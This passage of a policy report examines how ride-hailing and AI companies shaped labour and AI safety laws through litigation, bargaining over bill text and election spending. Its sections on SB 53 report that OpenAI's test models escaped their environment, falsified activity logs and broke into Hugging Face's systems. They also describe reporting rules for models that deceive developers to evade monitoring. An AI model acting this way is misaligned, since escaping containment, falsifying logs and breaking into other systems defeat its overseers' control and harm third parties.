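Penalties can narrow the gap. The New Jersey Department of Labor (2025) announced that Lyft had paid $19.4 million after an audit found that it had misclassified more than 100,000 drivers from 2014 to 2017. About $10.8 million of this was unpaid contributions to unemployment insurance and similar funds, and penalties and interest added almost 80 percent to that amount. But Lyft paid about ten years late on average, so the extra charge was equivalent to interest of roughly 6 percent a year. A young company that was losing money would have struggled to borrow at that rate. Lyft paid under protest, and New Jersey is still auditing 2019 to 2021.

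### Uber v. Aslam

Uber drivers in Britain won a ruling on their employment status, which the *O'Connor* drivers never did. British law voids contract terms that stop people from taking employment claims to a tribunal, so Uber could not force Yaseen Aslam, James Farrar and their fellow claimants into arbitration. They won at a tribunal in 2016 and at every later stage. In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that they were "workers," a category between employee and contractor that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays but no protection against unfair dismissal.

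The court looked at how Uber ran the service and gave little weight to how its contracts described it. Uber set the fares and the contract terms, used passenger ratings to manage drivers, penalized those who declined too many trips, and kept passengers and drivers from dealing with each other directly. The court also upheld the tribunal's finding that drivers were working whenever they were in their licensed area, logged in, and willing to accept trips.

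Uber first said that the decision applied only to a small group of people who had used the app in 2016. In March 2021 it announced that all of its drivers in Britain, more than 70,000, would receive the minimum wage, holiday pay and a pension. But the new policy, like Proposition 22, guaranteed the wage only for engaged time. A driver who waited for 20 minutes of every hour would be guaranteed the wage for 40 minutes, while the ruling appeared to require it for all 60. The announcement did not cover Uber's food couriers.

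Uber had some legal basis for excluding waiting time from drivers' pay. The court had said that waiting might not count as working time if drivers kept rival apps open, a practice that became more common in London after 2016. The judgment is final, but drivers who wanted to be paid for waiting had to bring new claims.

### Lawsuits against state AI laws

Arbitration clauses protect AI companies much less from safety rules than from consumer claims. OpenAI's terms require most American consumers to arbitrate and to give up class actions, which may deter claims over billing or privacy. But California's attorney general enforces SB 53, the state's 2025 safety law for frontier developers, and the victims of a catastrophe caused by an AI model might never have used it or agreed to its terms.

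The platform companies' best results in court relied on federal statutes that override state and local law: the Federal Arbitration Act in *O'Connor* and the antitrust laws in Seattle. No federal statute plainly overrides state AI safety laws, so companies challenging one need a constitutional argument. *Olson* shows how weak the equal-protection argument is against economic regulation. The First Amendment is more promising because judges review laws about speech far more strictly.

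The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, so a company can argue that a law requiring it to publish information about its models is compelled speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are lenient toward rules that make a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells, but they are much stricter when a rule demands opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled for X, Elon Musk's social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. California settled the following year and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

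Musk's AI company, xAI, used this argument against a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they train on. It sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, and also claimed that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. In April xAI sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department, which had set up a task force for such cases under the December 2025 executive order, joined on xAI's side. In May, before the law had taken effect and without xAI having won a judgment, Colorado's legislature replaced it with a weaker one.

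OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not plaintiffs in either xAI case. The compelled-speech argument looks weaker against a law like SB 53 than it did for X. A report that a model caused a serious incident is a statement of fact, and the state receives it privately. A published safety framework is closer to opinion because it sets out how a company judges catastrophic risks. But the company chooses the content, and several developers published frameworks before any law required them to.

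Even a weak lawsuit could help AI developers if a judge suspended the law while the case was pending. Developers release new models every few months, so a suspension as long as the one Uber and Lyft won over arbitration would let them release several generations of models without the required safeguards.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Litigation can also burden a company's critics. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI. Encode AI was campaigning for SB 53, then in its last weeks before the legislature. The subpoena demanded, among other things, his private communications about the bill. OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including the Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

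The subpoenas came from a lawsuit in which Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode AI had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with him. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Encode AI and the Midas Project both denied taking money from Musk.

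Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about funding but is less convincing on the request for messages about SB 53, which had no obvious bearing on Musk's claims. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment," wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great." Calvin objected to the demand and handed over no documents, and by his account OpenAI did not pursue it. SB 53 became law that September, and Musk lost his case in May 2026 because a jury found that he had sued too late. The subpoenas still took up small organizations' time and cost them legal fees, and the head of the Midas Project said they had made it hard for his group to buy insurance.

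Uber went further in Meyer's price-fixing case. It hired investigators who lied to acquaintances of Meyer and his lawyer to get information about the two men, and in 2016 the judge barred Uber from using what they found. OpenAI used a procedure that the law allows, and Calvin could refuse, in which case the company would have to ask a judge to enforce its demand.

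## Bargaining over the text of a law

A company that expects to lose a vote or a lawsuit can still negotiate over what the law will require. Usually, the company accepts some new duties and the legislature leaves out the one the company fears most. Uber and Lyft most feared having to classify their drivers as employees. Opponents of California's first AI safety bill objected loudly to liability, the duty to pay for harm that a company's model helps cause.

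### An early offer in California

Uber and Lyft proposed such a bargain in 2019, while AB 5 was before the legislature. Their leaders wrote in a newspaper that June that drivers should remain contractors but could have paid time off, help with retirement planning and better pay for time spent carrying passengers. They also suggested a drivers' association in place of a union. The Intercept cited a Barclays estimate, higher than the one Quartz published, that employing their California drivers would cost Uber $500 million a year and Lyft $290 million. The companies could afford to offer drivers a lot to avoid costs on that scale.

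The offer divided the unions. The Teamsters and the Service Employees International Union met with the companies but denied negotiating a weaker bill. Héctor Figueroa, who led a New York branch of the service employees' union, accused colleagues in California of "working to cut a backroom deal." The unions had some reason to listen, because AB 5 could not create a federal right to unionize, while a bargain might have created a state right.

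The legislature passed AB 5 without the exemption, and the companies then sought it through a ballot measure. In later disputes, drivers' organizations accepted terms similar to those of 2019.

### Washington, 2022

Uber, Lyft and the Drivers Union agreed on a Washington State bill that the governor signed in March 2022. It set minimum pay for the time and distance a driver travels with a passenger: $1.38 a mile and 59 cents a minute in Seattle, and $1.17 and 34 cents elsewhere in the state. A six-mile trip lasting 20 minutes would pay at least $20.08 in Seattle and $13.82 outside it. Drivers also gained sick leave, workers' compensation and a right to challenge their removal from the app. A fee of 15 cents a trip pays for a center that helps them bring these challenges.

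In return, the law declares that drivers are not employees as long as the company lets them choose their hours and work for competitors. The companies also escaped further regulation by cities. Seattle's drivers kept roughly the rates their city council had set but lost the chance of the council raising them. Drivers elsewhere, who had no minimum before, gained more.

### Minnesota, 2024

In March 2024 the Minneapolis city council overrode the mayor's veto and set drivers' minimum pay at $1.40 a mile and 51 cents a minute. Lyft said it would leave the city, and Uber said it would leave the whole metropolitan area. In May Governor Tim Walz, who had vetoed a statewide pay bill a year earlier, signed a compromise of $1.28 a mile and 31 cents a minute. It applies throughout the state and bars cities from setting their own rates.

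Analysts working for the state had estimated that drivers needed 89 cents a mile and 49 cents a minute to earn the equivalent of Minneapolis's minimum wage after accounting for expenses and waiting time. The table applies all three rates to two trips.

| | Six miles in 20 minutes | Fifteen miles in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis ordinance | $18.60 | $31.20 |
| State analysts' minimum-wage equivalent | $15.14 | $23.15 |
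| State law | $13.88 | $25.40 |

Under the state law, drivers are paid well for a fast highway trip, but their pay for a slow city trip falls below the analysts' estimate. Drivers also gained insurance against injuries at work and a way to appeal removal from the app. The companies avoided the city's higher rates, and the law did not make drivers employees. The companies' threat to leave helped them, because they had already left Austin in 2016, but it did not exempt them from pay rules.

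### California, 2025

California's 2025 bargain involved two bills. AB 1340 let ride-hailing drivers unionize and negotiate with the companies while remaining contractors. SB 371 cut the insurance that Uber and Lyft must carry for accidents caused by another motorist with little or no insurance. The governor and legislative leaders announced the agreement in August, and the governor signed both bills in October.

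The companies previously had to carry $1 million of this coverage. The new minimum is $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident. Lyft's chief executive expected the change to save about $200 million and said it could help reduce fares.

If an uninsured driver hits an Uber and a passenger has $400,000 in losses, the company's policy could have covered all of it under the old rule. Now it may cover only $60,000, and she must seek the rest from her own insurance or from the uninsured driver, who probably can't pay. Passengers thus bore much of the cost of a deal between the companies and the union.

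The companies' gains are also more certain, because they save on premiums as soon as the lower limits apply, while drivers must first organize and then win a contract. Delivery couriers got nothing, because AB 1340 covers only ride-hailing.

### What drivers traded away

Levine (2025), in *Gig-Economy Myths and Missteps*, objects to any law that concedes contractor status in return for limited benefits. She argues that employment law already permits flexible schedules, so drivers give up valuable rights to keep flexibility they could have had as employees. Companies that misclassify their workers can save as much as 30 percent of labor costs. She cites an estimate that Uber and Lyft avoided $47 million in unemployment taxes, workers' compensation and paid-leave insurance in Massachusetts in 2023. She would prefer laws that guarantee employees flexible hours.

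Her argument is strongest where drivers had a realistic chance of becoming employees. Massachusetts had taken the companies to trial when it settled in 2024, so it gave up a case it might have won. California's drivers gave up much less in 2025, because Proposition 22 had already made them contractors and the courts had upheld it. In Minnesota the dispute was about pay rates. A bargain that leaves drivers without employee rights can still make them better off than they would have been without it.

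### SB 1047 and the companies' letters

In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and the attorney general could have sued for damages.

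OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright. In a letter to Wiener that August, OpenAI (2024) stressed its support for federal regulation, and Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) describes the company's warning that the bill would drive talent out of the state. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision in the letter. Meta objected that liability would discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Elon Musk supported the bill.

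Anthropic (2024) negotiated instead, promising in July to support the bill if the legislature accepted all its amendments. The amendments would have replaced most of the bill's prescriptions with deterrence. Each developer would write and publish its own safety plan, and the state would punish dishonesty about the plan but not judge its contents. If a poor plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic reasoned that a developer can train its model to refuse to help a terrorist, while a laptop maker has no way to stop one from using its product.

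Anthropic drew on its own experience to argue against prescriptive rules. Its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, and when they first applied it to a product launch, they found many ambiguities. A state agency with no experience of building AI models could easily have required the wrong precautions.

The table follows six of Anthropic's requests through the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 and into its successor, SB 53.

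| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after amendment | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the proposed state agency for frontier models | Dropped, but another agency got some of its powers | No new agency |
| Before any harm occurs, enforce little beyond honesty and adherence to the company's own plan | Partly accepted | Accepted |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, up from 72 hours | Not accepted | Accepted |
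| Remove contractors from whistleblower protection | Not accepted | Accepted |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud computing | Not accepted | No such checks |
| Link liability for a catastrophe to the quality of the safety plan | Accepted | No liability provision |

In August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. The company still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that the rules for auditors might distract them from safety.

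Legislators eventually removed almost everything Anthropic had asked them to, but Anthropic lost the liability rule it had called the core of its proposal. The table cannot show how much Anthropic's letters mattered, since trade associations wanted many of the same cuts.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in late September 2024. According to Mission Local, eight members of Congress from California had urged him to do so, calling the risks hypothetical. In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticized it for applying strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

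SB 53 addressed only the second complaint. Its duties are lighter, but it too covers only models trained with enormous computing power, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the neglect of small models had been decisive, the law Newsom signed a year later would likely cover more of them. The lighter duties probably mattered more to him than the coverage.

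### How SB 53 changed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on frontier AI policy. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and third-party assessment. Senator Scott Wiener then expanded SB 53, which had begun as a narrower bill, and his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the group's recommendations for the new provisions. On social media he summarized one change as "No liability," according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

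Wiener thus gave up the liability provisions before negotiations over SB 53's final text began. Victims of a catastrophe can still sue for negligence under ordinary law, but they will have to prove what reasonable care required without the guidance SB 1047 would have given the courts.

The industry's complaints changed with the bill. In 2024 opponents warned about liability and claimed, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail when others misused their products. By mid-2025, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, they were complaining about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and conflicting state laws, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. They were now objecting to disclosure itself, the lighter approach Wiener had adopted after the veto.

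In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly outside audits, as the governor's advisers had suggested. Audits would start only in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. In September, legislators made a long list of cuts that the committee's staff attributed to a wish "to address opposition concerns":

- They deleted the audits.
- They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
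- They raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.
- They removed contractors from whistleblower protection.
- They took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers, leaving another department to recommend changes to the legislature.
- They let companies send their assessments of models used internally to the state in confidence, in summary form, instead of publishing them.

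The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. The July text would have required a developer to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The final law requires a report only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Loss of control over a model no longer counts if it damages only property. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

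Employees also lost protection. San Francisco Public Press reported that the final wording protects only staff in critical safety roles, which excludes thousands of other employees, along with freelancers and board members.

One change made the bill stricter by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that defines a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50. Developers must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which is useful because a model can be dangerous before its release.

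When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, remained opposed to SB 53. Three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they would oppose the bill unless the legislature amended it further, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

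### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

Newspapers later described OpenAI as an opponent of SB 53, but the company said it had not opposed the bill. Both could cite OpenAI's letter to Newsom of August 11, 2025, as support. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with its rules if the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not name SB 53 or ask the governor to veto anything.

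OpenAI's proposal would have exempted OpenAI, which had announced that it would sign the European code and was already working with the federal government. Transformer pointed out that the European code requires developers to write safety frameworks but not to publish them in full. Californians would therefore have lost the public disclosure that SB 53 was meant to add.

The legislature adopted a much narrower version of this idea. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules in place of California's if the federal rules are at least as strict. Signing a foreign code or a voluntary agreement does not exempt a company from California's rules.

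### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That September, San Francisco Public Press contrasted California's late cuts with New York's stiff fines and broader coverage. But in December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act only with amendments that brought much of it into line with California's SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
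|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers above a computing threshold, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Duties before release | Safety plan, risk assessment and shutdown ability; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and a summary of risk assessments | Safety plan and safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and a summary of risk assessments |
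| Liability for harm | State could sue for damages | None added | None added | None added |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

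SB 1047's penalties for a model that cost $100 million in computing would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as New York's original limits. Because the penalties rose with computing cost, a developer that spent $1 billion could have faced $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times SB 53's limit of $1 million. That limit is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company subject to SB 53's main duties.

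New York's amendments removed the act's strongest safeguard, a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. They kept the 72-hour deadline that Anthropic had called too short in California. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support for the amended act, so they could evidently accept the deadline, although it takes effect only in January 2027.

Illinois then adopted the audit requirement that California had abandoned. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, two years earlier than the start date California had considered. The law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require such audits.

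### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

By July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally had escaped their test environment, falsified some of their own activity logs and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

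On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. The legislative session had only ten days left, so there was little time to act on the request that year.

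A desire to burden rivals could explain part of this reversal. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," and the extended law would impose similar costs on others. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the protections might still be necessary.

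Kimura's point about small companies depends on who would have to comply. If the new duties applied only above the existing $500 million revenue threshold, they would fall on Google, Meta and Anthropic, which can afford them, and spare most startups. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI had asked California to exempt smaller developers. Its request for the new duties would look more like an attempt to shut out competition if it also wanted a lower threshold.

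OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation, and California's attorney general had announced an investigation. OpenAI's proposal covered conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. This wording closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not cover a model that deceived its developer without attacking anyone else.

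The request, like the talks over Adam's Law, was part of OpenAI's broader shift toward shaping state rules. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that in September 2026 the company supported four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors, though it still wanted national rules.

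### Whether the bargaining improved the rules

Some of the changes improved the drafting. Anthropic noticed that one passage of SB 1047 could have stopped outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it. It also argued reasonably against letting a new agency prescribe precautions when nobody yet knew which ones worked. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report with a dozen contributors from several institutions, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Some of the contributors have since joined AI companies, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Enacting a weaker bill also protects people more than passing a stronger one that the governor vetoes.

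The September 2025 cuts are harder to defend as improvements to the drafting. Lowering a fine from $10 million to $1 million does not make a duty clearer or easier to follow. A shortage of auditors could not justify deleting the audit requirement, since the July text had already given the industry more than four years to find auditors. Anthropic had objected in 2024 that protecting contractors would cover everyone from data labelers to food vendors, but legislators could have met that objection by protecting only contractors who work on safety.

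The incident at OpenAI is a practical test of the narrower definitions. The July 2025 wording required developers to report a model that used deception to escape its controls or monitoring, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI's models had falsified activity logs during a test of their hacking ability, so the earlier wording would probably have required a report. Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would also have covered the incident. He has an interest in defending his vetoed bill, but its definition of a safety incident did include a model acting on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

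A report would have told the state about the break-in without depending on OpenAI's goodwill, though it would not have prevented it. The outside researchers investigated the break-in with OpenAI's permission and agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An auditor appointed under SB 1047 would have had a legal duty to check compliance. Ziosi also wants California to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, a goal that is hard to reconcile with the deletions of 2025.

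Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 was designed to be updated. The legislature can amend it by an ordinary vote, which it cannot do with Proposition 22. But the attorney general can no longer use regulations to change which developers the law covers, so that change requires a new bill and another round of bargaining.

The September cuts to SB 53 fit Carpenter and Moss's idea of weak capture better than the rest of the bill's history does. An official document ties the cuts to the opposition's concerns, and several cuts reduced protection without an obvious public benefit. But the document does not identify which company or trade association won each cut, and the law still created duties that California had lacked.

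Later bargaining has recovered some of what California gave up. New York kept the shorter reporting deadline, Illinois requires audits, and OpenAI has asked for monitoring of unreleased models. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act restores liability, even though Anthropic once argued for it. Both laws leave out the largest potential cost to companies, much as Washington's bargain did by leaving drivers without employee status.

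## Spending on elections

Before the 2026 midterm elections, AI executives, investors and companies spent heavily to influence which politicians they would have to bargain with over bills. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from them to political groups tied to the industry. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

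### The crypto model

The AI groups copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies fund to get friendlier rules from Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who favor rules the industry dislikes, and giving money to allies or potential allies in both parties.

Spending against a few politicians is meant to deter the others. A committee with $100 million could spend $10 million against each of ten members of Congress, out of 535. No member knows in advance who the ten will be, and most have little to gain from opposing an industry that few of their voters think about. If enough of them decide not to oppose the industry, the committee gets what it wants without changing many votes in elections.

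Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who led the Senate's banking committee and was skeptical of crypto. When he lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career." In July 2025 members of both parties in Congress voted to pass a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of crypto token. The president's support for crypto helped the law pass, and fear of Fairshake may have helped too.

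The rest of the method, which White (2026) calls "back the winners" in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, is cheaper. The committee gives fairly small amounts to candidates who are almost certain to win, which earns their goodwill and improves its record.

### Two AI networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It supports Democrats through one super PAC, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. Fortune (2025) reported that Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, was also a spokesman for Fairshake.

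According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, the main committee had raised $75.5 million in disclosed money by the end of March 2026, almost all of it from four people. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $12.5 million each.

The network announced more money than its election filings show. In April it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Filings tracked by Citation Needed, White's newsletter, show $80.8 million for the whole network by the autumn. Some of the gap may be pledges that donors had not yet paid, and some may be money held by Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

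It is also hard to tell where the money went. In May, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) announced a complaint to the Federal Election Commission alleging that Think Big and American Mission had hidden their spending by paying for services through shell companies. The Intercept later reported that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

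Public First started some months after Leading the Future, to oppose it and support stronger rules. Its central organization is a nonprofit, Public First Action, whose founders include Brad Carson, the former congressman who criticized the June preemption draft. Like Leading the Future, Public First has a super PAC for each party, and it also has a bipartisan one. Public First Action put its fundraising total at $80 million at the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). That figure is harder to check than a super PAC's, because a nonprofit of this kind can keep its donors private.

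Its largest known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC, and that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. The OpenAI employees were giving money to oppose a network that their company's president had helped to fund.

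Anthropic (2026) states that neither of its donations may be used to influence a candidate's election. In the second quarter of 2026, however, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC. Under Anthropic's terms, that money had to come from other donors. But a restricted gift still helps a group's election work indirectly, because it pays for staff and issue advertising that other donors' money would otherwise cover.

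When Anthropic announced the first gift, it argued that the policies it was supporting would increase scrutiny of companies like itself (Anthropic, 2026). By that argument, Anthropic would be a surrogate representative for the public, much as Collier, Dubal and Carter thought Uber was for its customers.

AI-focused super PACs had raised $107 million by mid-August, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). Leading the Future's network raised about $76 million of that, and Public First's committees and all others raised the remaining $31 million or so. Yet the two sides spent similar amounts in the primaries, because Leading the Future left much of its money unspent.

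### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. By July of that year, the network had spent $24.7 million across all its races. A third of the money went to opposing Democrats, and nearly all of that third was spent against Bores.

The attack on Bores drew a larger response. The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on the year's congressional primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million of that, so Public First spent about $13 million. Together with other groups that favored AI safety rules, Public First spent $19 million on his behalf, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

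Bores came second of five candidates on June 23, behind Micah Lasher, who took 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had been the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and on election night he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. The seat still went to a supporter of AI regulation, so any benefit Leading the Future got from its $8 million was in warning other politicians.

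Bores' defeat was an ambiguous warning. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, whose messages OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, told Axios that Bores had polled in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him and then came "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin has taken a side in this fight, and the $19 million spent on Bores' behalf could explain much of the rise. But Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result. Asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

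Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI." If he is right, the attack worked against the network's interests by turning what Culpepper calls quiet politics into noisy politics. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued on the eve of the primary that the crypto playbook does not work for AI. One likely reason is that voters already had opinions about AI. In an NBC News poll that March, 57 percent said AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

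### How safe seats inflate a win rate

After the November election, a Fairshake spokesman said the committee had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite from the competitive ones. Its count differs from Fairshake's by a race or two.

| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Races | Won | Win rate |
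|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

Fairshake's candidates won only slightly more than half of competitive races. If it had given a token sum to another 100 sure winners, its overall win rate would have risen to 96 percent without changing any result. Its record was much worse when measured in dollars, because competitive races cost much more than safe ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. In Ohio, Brown won even though the crypto industry spent more than $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate.

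An industry can still benefit from backing a candidate for a safe seat, because the winner votes on bills, may sit on an important committee and is likely to serve for years. In July, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, described the group's aim as "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions." Giving to sure winners serves that aim, but it isn't evidence that the group can decide elections.

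### The November results

Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He interprets this as a retreat forced by public anger over data centers and jobs. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million unspent, which fits his explanation. But a group that wants allies in both parties also has reason to avoid the races that decide which party controls Congress. The 5 percent figure also understates the networks' willingness to enter competitive races, because the primary effectively decides who wins a safe district, and most of their primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt.

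AI super PACs spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general-election race. Leading the Future's committees backed the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and became the first Democrat the state had elected to the Senate since 1998. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White counts nearly $4.1 million, including money spent on Graham's primary runoff.

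The table uses White's figures and lists the competitive races with AI money that news organizations had called by the morning after the election. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative pro-AI group, and Guardrails Alliance is made up of tech workers and activists who want stronger rules.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result for the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Lost |
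| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $1 million for Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Lost |
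| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Won |

The Republican lost in eight of these nine races. The side that wanted lighter regulation did badly mainly because it had backed Republicans, and the Republican whom Public First backed in Alabama also lost. Public First's success in Colorado came against a Republican incumbent in a Democratic year.

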